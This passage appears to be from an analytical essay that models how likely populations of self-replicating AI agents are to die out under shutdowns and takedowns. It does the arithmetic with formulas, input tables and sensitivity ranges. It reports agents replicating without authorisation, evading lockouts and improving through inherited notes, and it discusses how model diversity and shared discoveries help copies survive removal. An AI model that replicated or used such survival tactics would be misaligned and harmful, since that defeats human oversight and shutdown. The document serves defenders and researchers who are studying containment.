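Shared failures make a population of copies easier to stop, but they help less if the monitor is itself a language model. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers without seeing the correct solutions. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, one Qwen model judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers to be correct, but only 67% of a more accurate Llama model's. If monitors are similarly lenient towards agents that resemble them, a monitor built on the same model as the copies would have lower coverage than its tests on other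 models suggest.

A population could also mix models, deliberately or by necessity. According to Tom's Hardware, Zhou and Freeman note that a real replicator could run different models on different devices, which makes a mixed swarm a more realistic worst case than a population built on one model. Whether mixing protects the population depends on how the models divide the work. If a population uses three models and defenders have an independent 30% chance of disabling each, the population has a 2.7% chance of stopping when any one model can keep it going. When every model does a job that the others can't, that chance rises to 66%, compared with 30% for a population that depends on a single model. Zhou and Freeman's replication test was of the second type, since no device joined without the large model in control.

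### The argument about software monoculture

Dan Geer, Bruce Schneier and five other security specialists made a similar argument about computers under attack in *CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly* (2003). They argued that because most of the world's computers ran Microsoft's operating system, most were vulnerable to the same worms and viruses at the same time. They wanted governments to reduce this dependence on one supplier.

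Ken Birman and Fred Schneider replied in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009) that this was too simple. Many attacks exploit mistakes in how people set up a system, and experts can set up a uniform system well once and copy that setup everywhere. For attacks on flaws in the software itself, they favoured automatic randomisation, which varies the internal details of each installation without changing how people use it. They therefore recommended combining a monoculture with artificial diversity.

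People disagree partly because they fear different outcomes. Suppose each operating system has a 10% chance of a disastrous flaw in a given year. If every machine runs the same system, there is a 10% chance that all of them are exposed. If the machines are split equally among ten systems with independent flaws, the chance that all are exposed falls to one in ten billion, but the chance that at least some are exposed rises to 65%. The average number of exposed machines is the same in both cases. Diversity therefore suits someone who wants to avoid losing every machine at once, but it suits a company less well if one breached machine is enough to ruin it.

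A population of copies survives if one viable line does, so it gains more from diversity than such a company does. Anything that spreads does so more easily when its hosts are alike, because the same way in works on every host. But if its own copies are alike, it is easier to stop, because the same countermeasure works against each of them. WannaCry spread through a Windows flaw that its hosts shared, and it was stopped through a domain lookup built into its copies.

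Variety among hosts lowers m, the mean number of offspring in the extinction formula. If a program works on only one of nine equally common types of machine, an m of 1.1 falls to 0.12. Variety is a weaker defence against AI agents because they can adapt to unfamiliar machines. Zhou and Freeman's small model set up its software on eight of nine types of hardware, so by the same calculation it would lose only a ninth of its offspring. That would lower an m of 1.1 to 0.98, just below the threshold of 1, but a population with an m of 1.2 would stay above it. This calculation overstates the agent's success because setting up software is only one of the steps in copying.

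### Notes that pass from parent to copy

The differences considered so far are fixed when a copy starts, but copies can also learn and pass on what they have learnt. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* reports that Anthropic let successive instances of Qwen3.5-9B read notes left by their predecessors, and that the success rate rose from 45% to 84% by the fifth generation. The article compares this to Lamarck's theory of evolution, in which parents pass on traits they acquire during their lives.

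An improvement of this size can decide whether a population survives. If each copy makes two attempts and each succeeds with probability 0.45, then m = 0.9 and extinction is certain. If the success probability instead rises in equal steps from 0.45 in the first generation to 0.84 in the fifth and stays there, one founder's line dies out with probability 47%. The calculation starts with the fifth generation, for which q = (0.16/0.84)² = 0.036, and works back one generation at a time. The 47% is an illustration of the mechanism, not a forecast, because the two attempts and the equal steps are assumptions and the experiment tested a task under simplified conditions.

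If notes pass only from parent to offspring and every line improves on the same schedule, the founders' lines are still independent, and the probability that ten of them all die out is 0.05%. The notes may also make the lines more different, since each line records its own experience. If any copy can read any other copy's notes, the lines become more alike.

### When one copy's success helps all the others

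The main difficulty for the argument from shared fates is that identical copies, though they share their weaknesses, can also use one another's discoveries without modification. A solution that one copy finds should work for the rest because they run the same program. Jensen's inequality does not resolve this difficulty, because the comparison between shared and separate fates is for lines with the same average prospects, and sharing discoveries improves those averages.

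Suppose ten founders each have a 10% chance of finding an improvement before their first attempts, and their descendants inherit it. Without sharing, a line benefits only if its own founder finds the improvement. Sharing raises each line's chance of benefiting from 10% to 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%, because all ten lines benefit if any founder finds it. The last column gives the added probability of a total removal at which sharing stops being an advantage.

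| Success per attempt, without and with the improvement | Extinction, not shared | Extinction, shared | Added removal risk that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 and 0.55 | 71% | 36% | 55% |
| 0.55 and 0.65 | 1.0% | 0.6% | 0.4% |

In the first row, the copies cannot sustain themselves without the improvement, so sharing it helps a great deal. It would still help on balance even if it exposed all ten to a one-in-two chance of total removal. The copies in the second row can already grow, so ten such lines rarely all die out by themselves, and an extra removal risk of half a percent is enough to outweigh the benefit of sharing. Shared success therefore matters most while a population is struggling to establish itself, and shared removal has the larger effect once it can grow steadily. Crawley and Tanaka's cooperative agents, which have a critical population size, are a stronger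 version of the first case.

The same channel can have both effects. OpenAI's agents spread their findings through a message board in July, and the board later helped OpenAI trace them.

If removals are partial and keep happening, the population can last if r + δ ln s is positive, so sharing helps if it raises the growth rate r by more than it lowers δ ln s. Suppose removals come every 30 days, and sharing makes the copies so alike that each removal leaves one copy in 128 instead of one in eight. To compensate, r has to rise by ln(16)/30 = 0.092 a day, which means doubling every three days instead of every five. That is a large increase, but the rise in success from 45% to 84% might produce a larger one if it carried over to real copying.

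## Put the estimate together and check it

Suppose three populations each start with ten copies that are equally good at copying themselves. The first depends on one provider's model, the second consists of identical copies that carry their own weights, and the third carries the weights of five different models. The independence rule gives each a 1.8% chance of dying out. With shared removals included, the chance of dying out within a year is about 51% for the first, 9% for the second and 4% for the third. Nobody has measured the inputs behind those three figures, so the procedure also has to include varying the inputs to see how much the results change.

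1. Define extinction, including what counts as a copy, and choose a time horizon.
2. Calculate qⁿ from the risks that each copy faces separately.
3. List the parts that the copies share and who can act on each.
4. Choose a model of removal: one event, recurring events, or removal triggered by a discovery.
5. Give each input a low, a middle and a high value, and mark the ones that are assumptions.
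6. Adjust for differences between copies.
7. Calculate the result for every combination of inputs, and report the range and the input that moves it most.

### What counts as a copy, and for how long

Crawley and Tanaka count a unit only if it is an active system that can help add more units. Copied weights on a disk don't count, and neither does a hijacked machine. A controller and the helpers it directs count as one unit if they act as one system, so a model split across fifteen TV boxes is one copy. Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, who co-wrote a well-known study of the Mirai botnet, cites this splitting in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* as one reason "self-replicating" is something of a misnomer for Anthropic's experiment.

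A hosted copy that is temporarily suspended is harder to classify. AI Central's *Agents Attack* describes one such suspension, which began on 12 June 2026 and lasted eighteen days. The calculation below counts such a copy as alive, and defines extinction as a moment within one year when no copy is running or able to resume by itself.

The estimate depends on the time horizon. With the same inputs, the second population has a 9% chance of dying out within one year and a 53% chance within ten.

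For the baseline, each copy makes two attempts that each succeed with probability 0.55, as in the running example, so q = 0.669 and q¹⁰ = 1.8%. If a generation takes about 16.5 hours, the expected number of copies doubles every five days. This generation time is longer than copying took on Palisade's well-equipped servers but shorter than setting up the software takes on a TV box. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* reports that this setup took more than a day even for a small model. A year contains about 530 generations, so nearly every line that is going to die out by itself has done so by the end of the year.

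The baseline is already uncertain because results change quickly near the threshold of m = 1. The independence rule gives an extinction probability of 0.03% when the success probability is 0.60 and 20% when it is 0.52. In Takashita's simulation with eight attempts per agent, no runs escaped at m = 0.9 and 21% did at m = 1.1.

### Who can act, and what makes them act

The hosted copies share a model, and its owner can switch it off. Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* points out that the attacking agents' weights never left OpenAI's machines in July, so somebody could have shut them down as a last resort. The list should name who can act, because a victim usually can't do as much as the owner. For example, after Hugging Face locked the agents out, they turned back to OpenAI's own infrastructure, as ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* describes.

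The identical weight-carrying copies share a model file, a surrounding program and the need to move a very large file to each new machine. Jamieson O'Reilly, the security specialist quoted earlier, thinks moving that file would get them detected. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, he compares sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network to swinging a ball and chain in a china shop. Copies in the five-model population share less, but they may still use the same surrounding program and would still have to move large files.

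No single organisation can withdraw either weight-carrying population. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests capping resources and the number of agents, but a company has to set the caps before it deploys the agents.

Which removal model applies depends on what prompts defenders to act and whether survivors can rebuild before the next action. If a provider withdraws a model for good, that is a single removal. Removals recur if several defenders act at different times for their own reasons and survivors can regrow in between. If defenders act because somebody has found a copy, the rate of removals rises with the number of copies, and the discovery model applies.

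One model can serve as a check on another. The two weight-carrying populations below face an average of two shared removals a year at a size of 1,000 copies. At the earlier discovery rate of 0.001 per copy per day, people would find an average of one of those copies a day, so only about one find in 180 could lead to a shared removal. That is plausible if most finders only clean their own machine. If every find led to the immediate removal of all the copies, the population would almost never have reached 1,000, and the recurring model would be the wrong one to use.

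The discovery rate could be much higher. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. If the rate is constant, that is 0.069 per copy per day, and ten founders that double every five days would have a 1.7% chance of reaching 20 copies before the first discovery, compared with 93% at the earlier rate. However, the median covers only intrusions that somebody eventually detected, in organisations that were looking, so it is weak evidence about household devices.

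### Formulas and inputs

For the hosted population, the formula for a single total removal applies:

probability of extinction = c + (1 − c)qⁿ,

where c is the product of the same three probabilities as before, which the table below lists.

The weight-carrying populations need a limit on their size. A population that doubled every five days for a year would multiply by about 10²², and suitable machines would run out long before that. Air and colleagues think that finding reachable, vulnerable servers with the right processors is probably the main bottleneck for replication in the wild. Suppose, then, that the population stays near N = 1,000 copies once it has grown. A shared removal that leaves a share s of them ends the population with probability

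a = [1 − s(1 − q)]ᴺ.

If removals arrive at random at the rate δ, those that end the population arrive at the rate δa, and the probability that none comes within a time T is e^(−δTa). Including the chance that the founders' lines all fail by themselves,

probability of extinction = 1 − (1 − qⁿ)e^(−δTa).

This assumes that survivors have time to rebuild. Ten copies need about a month to become 1,000 again, and the average gap between removals is six months.

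The earlier condition for lasting survival, r + δ ln s > 0, would be misleading here because it assumes the population has unlimited room to grow. Such a population could grow so much in six months that the condition holds comfortably even if each removal leaves one copy in a thousand. With a limit of 1,000 copies, the same removal leaves one copy on average.

The five-model population needs one more input, the probability w that a removal works on every model. If it misses one model entirely, about 200 copies remain, and the chance that all their lines then die out on their own is negligible, so a becomes wa. The surviving models would probably also take over the space left by the removed copies. *The rise of mega botnets weaponizing hacked devices for internet-scale attacks* (Jacobs, 2025) reports that after US authorities acted against one botnet in 2025, rivals quickly took over up to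 95,000 of the freed machines, and Aisuru took more than a quarter of them.

| Input | Population | Low | Middle | High | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders, n | All | 10 | 10 | 10 | Chosen |
| Success per copying attempt | All | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.52 | Assumed |
| Provider withdraws the model within a year | Hosted | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.95 | Assumed |
| No copy can continue without it | Hosted | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | Assumed |
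| Nobody reverses the withdrawal | Hosted | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.98 | Assumed |
| Size limit, N | Both weight-carrying | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | Assumed |
| Shared removals a year, δ | Both weight-carrying | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | Assumed |
| Coverage, 1 − s | Both weight-carrying | 90% | 99% | 99.9% | Assumed |
| Removal works on every model, w | Five models | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Assumed |

"Low" and "high" refer to the resulting probability of extinction, which is why the success probabilities run downwards.

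There is no evidence for w, and the evidence restricts the other values only loosely. At OpenAI, one warning in four led to a lasting stop. If a provider received five warnings in a year and each independently had that chance of leading to a stop, the provider would act with probability 76%, close to the middle value of 0.8. Two removals a year matches the six months between the first two actions against Kelihos, but Sality's operators went far longer without one. The malware record isn't precise enough to distinguish 99% coverage from 99.9%, so the range has to include both.

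### Results

| | Hosted | Identical weights | Five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | c + (1 − c)qⁿ | 1 − (1 − qⁿ)e^(−δTa) | 1 − (1 − qⁿ)e^(−δTwa) |
| Independence rule, middle value | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Shared removal, middle values | 51% | 8.7% | 3.9% |
| Average over all combinations | 47% | 32% | 19% |
| Lowest and highest combination | 14% to 87% | 0.03% to 97% | 0.03% to 90% |

For the weight-carrying populations, the full range is so wide that it rules out almost nothing. The average is more informative, but it adds the assumption that the low, middle and high values deserve equal weight. For identical copies, the average is almost four times the result from the middle values because a third of the combinations have 99.9% coverage, where extinction is likely. Reporting only the result from the middle values would hide this possibility.

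The next table changes one input at a time from its low to its high value and keeps the others in the middle.

| Input changed | Hosted | Identical weights | Five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success per copying attempt | 50% to 60% | 0.8% to 49% | 0.3% to 30% |
| Provider withdraws the model | 33% to 61% | n/a | n/a |
| No copy can continue | 30% to 65% | n/a | n/a |
| Nobody reverses it | 40% to 56% | n/a | n/a |
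| Shared removals a year | n/a | 3.6% to 15% | 2.3% to 6.0% |
| Coverage | n/a | 1.8% to 77% | 1.8% to 36% |
| Removal works on every model | n/a | n/a | 2.5% to 6.0% |

For hosted copies, the most important input is whether any copy can continue on another model. The formula assumes that an incomplete withdrawal removes no copies. If the withdrawal instead leaves only one copy running, that copy's line dies out with probability 0.669, and the overall estimate rises from 51% to 65%.

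If each founder's line had a separate risk of total removal, with the same c, all ten lines would die out with probability 17%. Sharing the risk raises this probability to 51%.

Coverage matters most for both weight-carrying populations, followed by copying success. The frequency of removals matters much less. Doubling removals to four a year raises the identical copies' chance of extinction from 8.7% to 15%, whereas leaving one copy in a thousand instead of one in a hundred raises it to 77%. An error in N matters as much as an error in coverage, because the result depends on sN. With room for 133,000 copies, Anthropic's estimate for a botnet the size of Kimwolf, a removal would need about 99.998% coverage to have an even chance of ending the population. N could also rise if replicators reached better hardware. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices,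 Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's experiments didn't demonstrate replication through commercial data centres, but the company thinks future systems could target them.

The five-model formula leaves out the possibility that defenders remove the models one after another. With the middle values, including it would add well under one percentage point, because it would take at least five successful removals in a year, and the average is two. It would add more if removals were frequent and thorough.

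### When extinction isn't the end

A population with no running copies can come back if somebody still has the files and a reason to use them. The operator may have prepared for a shutdown. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) reports that after the FBI seized the websites of several booters (services that sell attacks to knock other sites offline) in December 2018, one booter moved to a new domain that had been registered in June and unused until then. Somebody may also release a better model. In the Rogue Replication Timeline, a fictional scenario based on *AI 2027*, a stolen model leaks and replaces most of the rogue agents already running.

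The simplest way to include this is a constant rate ν, the average number of releases a year that establish a new population. The probability that the copies die out and that no new population then appears for U years is

(probability of extinction) × e^(−νU).

For the hosted population, with its 51% chance of dying out, the results are as follows. The values of ν are assumed.

| Successful releases a year, ν | Extinct | Extinct, no return for 1 year | Extinct, no return for 10 years |
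|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51% | 46% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 51% | 31% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 51% | 7% | practically zero |

If the rate stays constant above zero, the probability that the population never returns is zero. As with total removals, this probability can be positive only if the rate falls fast enough, for example because interest fades or defences make old files useless. If the rate starts at 0.5 a year and halves every year, the expected total is 0.72, and the probability that the hosted copies die out and never return is 25%. Deleting every file of an open-weight model that many people have downloaded is nearly impossible, so its population would end permanently only for lack of willing operators or vulnerable machines.

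Even if each population is certain to die out, new releases may therefore keep copies running much of the time. If a successful release happens every two years on average, a population of the identical copies with 99.9% coverage lasts about eight months and is followed by a two-year gap, so copies are running about a quarter of the time. With 99% coverage, a population lasts almost fourteen years and copies are running 87% of the time.

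Releases matter even when the released agent can't sustain itself. *Evolutionary AI Control* (2026) warns that a safety system's guarantee may cover the successors it has registered but not the continuing production of new ones. It cites a 2003 disease model in which an infection keeps entering a population from outside, and each chain of cases dwindles unless the germ changes first.

The same can happen with copies. Ten founders with m = 0.9 produce about 90 further copies on average before they die out. Suppose one new copy in a thousand has an improvement that gives its line a 33% chance of lasting, as in the running example. One release then has about a 3% chance of leaving a lasting population, and twelve monthly releases together have about a 30% chance. An extinction estimate for a single release doesn't include the added chance from repeated releases.

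### Mistakes and how to notice them

The easiest mistake is to count one removal twice. If q comes from a record of real lines, some of those lines may have ended in the shared removals that c represents. This can be checked with a single founder, for which the formula must give the share of lines that died from all causes, 84% in the hosted example. Using 84% for q and then adding c again would give 92% for one founder, which contradicts the data, and 59% instead of 51% for ten.

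Partial removals need the same care, because some losses would have happened anyway. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026) reports that when an internet provider quarantined customers infected with the Mirai botnet, 92% of the infections were gone within 14 days, leaving 8%. Without any notification, 74% disappeared in the same period, leaving 26%. The quarantine therefore left about 31% of the infections that would otherwise have remained (8% divided by 26%). If the growth rate r already includes ordinary losses, s should be 0.31. Using 0.08 would roughly double the effect of each removal in the survival condition.

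Growth figures are easily mistaken for survival probabilities. Highload's *За 12 годин — 13 000 копій* reports that in a public simulator from Palisade Research, Claude Opus produces 13,000 copies in twelve hours, doubling about every 53 minutes. The researchers call this an upper bound, not a realistic forecast. The simulation also leaves out things that would end a population, such as a shortage of targets or an effective defence. One sign of the mistake is that the estimate is a number of copies instead of a probability. Another is that starting with ten founders instead of one changes only the scale of the result.

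A coverage figure taken from a press release usually measures only the share of the defenders' own list. In December 2018 the FBI seized 15 booter domains, but *DDoS Hide & Seek* had found 58 under just three common domain endings, so the seizure covered at most about a quarter of them. Coverage also depends on whether you count domains or booters, since *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) states that the 15 domains belonged to an operation that ended eight booters at once. A coverage figure isn't ready to go into the formula until someone has counted the whole population by the same method before and after the takedown.

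Holding the inputs constant assumes that neither side learns. Wu and colleagues treat a mismatch between the predicted and observed course as a sign that such an assumption has failed. Copies can learn from inherited notes, as in Anthropic's experiment. *Anthropic предупреждает* reports that the researchers expect such botnets to adapt to defensive measures by themselves. If 1,000 copies face three removals, each with 99.9% coverage, the population dies out with probability 98%. If coverage instead falls from 99.9% to 99% and then 90% as the copies adapt, the probability is 73%.

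Defenders' efforts can change too. *Assessing the Aftermath* describes British advertisements that warned people searching for booters that such attacks are illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months, but the effect vanished soon after the advertisements ended. One can check for such changes by estimating the rates from the first half of a record and seeing whether they predict the second half.

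Treating each copy as a separate chance is the easiest mistake to spot. With a thousand founders in the calculation, the answer for the hosted population should stay at about 50%, because c does not depend on n. The independence rule instead gives a number with more than 170 zeros after the decimal point. Defenders can make the same mistake in reverse. If all the copies run on household networks that nobody monitors, a thousand of them may offer hardly more chances of discovery than ten.

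### Measurements that would narrow the ranges

Since coverage matters most for copies that carry the weights, the most useful number is a count of survivors after a removal, but small tests can't supply it. If a removal leaves no survivors among N copies and copies escape independently, we can say with 95% confidence only that s, each copy's chance of escaping, is below about 3/N. Finding no survivors among 1,000 copies therefore shows that coverage is at least about 99.7%, which still allows an average of three survivors per 1,000 copies. Showing that coverage exceeds 99.99% takes about 30,000 copies. Pooling many small, isolated experiments would help if researchers also report failed removals.

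Such experiments should record which copies disappear together. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a simulated environment that would be a suitable starting point. In it, an automated process periodically shuts down some deployed services, and researchers watch whether the agents replicate. Researchers could run it twice with the same average loss, once shutting copies down at the same moment and once shutting each down separately. The difference in how often no copies are left would directly measure the effect of shared fates. Repeating the test with several models would give the first evidence about w.

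Existing tests of copying success are too small and stop too early. The largest Qwen model that Air and colleagues tested made a working copy in 9 of 47 runs, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 10% to 33%. A copy that got ten attempts would produce between one and three new copies on average, so we can't tell from these data whether a population would be on the threshold or triple each generation. Nobody has measured how many attempts a copy would get before somebody stopped it. Tests also have to follow the copies of copies, as RepliBench's "Recursive Replication" task does, according to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. If researchers keep adding new founders during a test, they can't infer m from the number of copies running. With m = 0.9 and one new founder per generation, the population settles at about ten copies and looks self-sustaining.

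Crawley and Tanaka would add measurements at different population sizes, because cooperating agents may succeed more often in larger groups. They note that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, but has published results on cybersecurity tasks only for groups of up to 16. They also want to know how many agents each success adds and how quickly defenders shut down unauthorised ones.

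A provider could get most of the inputs for the hosted estimate from a drill. It would withdraw a model inside a closed test environment, count the agents that carry on with another model, and record the time from the first warning to the decision. Digi24's *Agenții AI care scapă de sub control* reports that the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, has called for secure environments in which to study self-sustaining agents. Police and security companies could publish counts at fixed intervals after each takedown, using the same method as the count before the takedown. A year of such counts would show how many copies survived and whether a returning population had grown from those survivors or from a new release.
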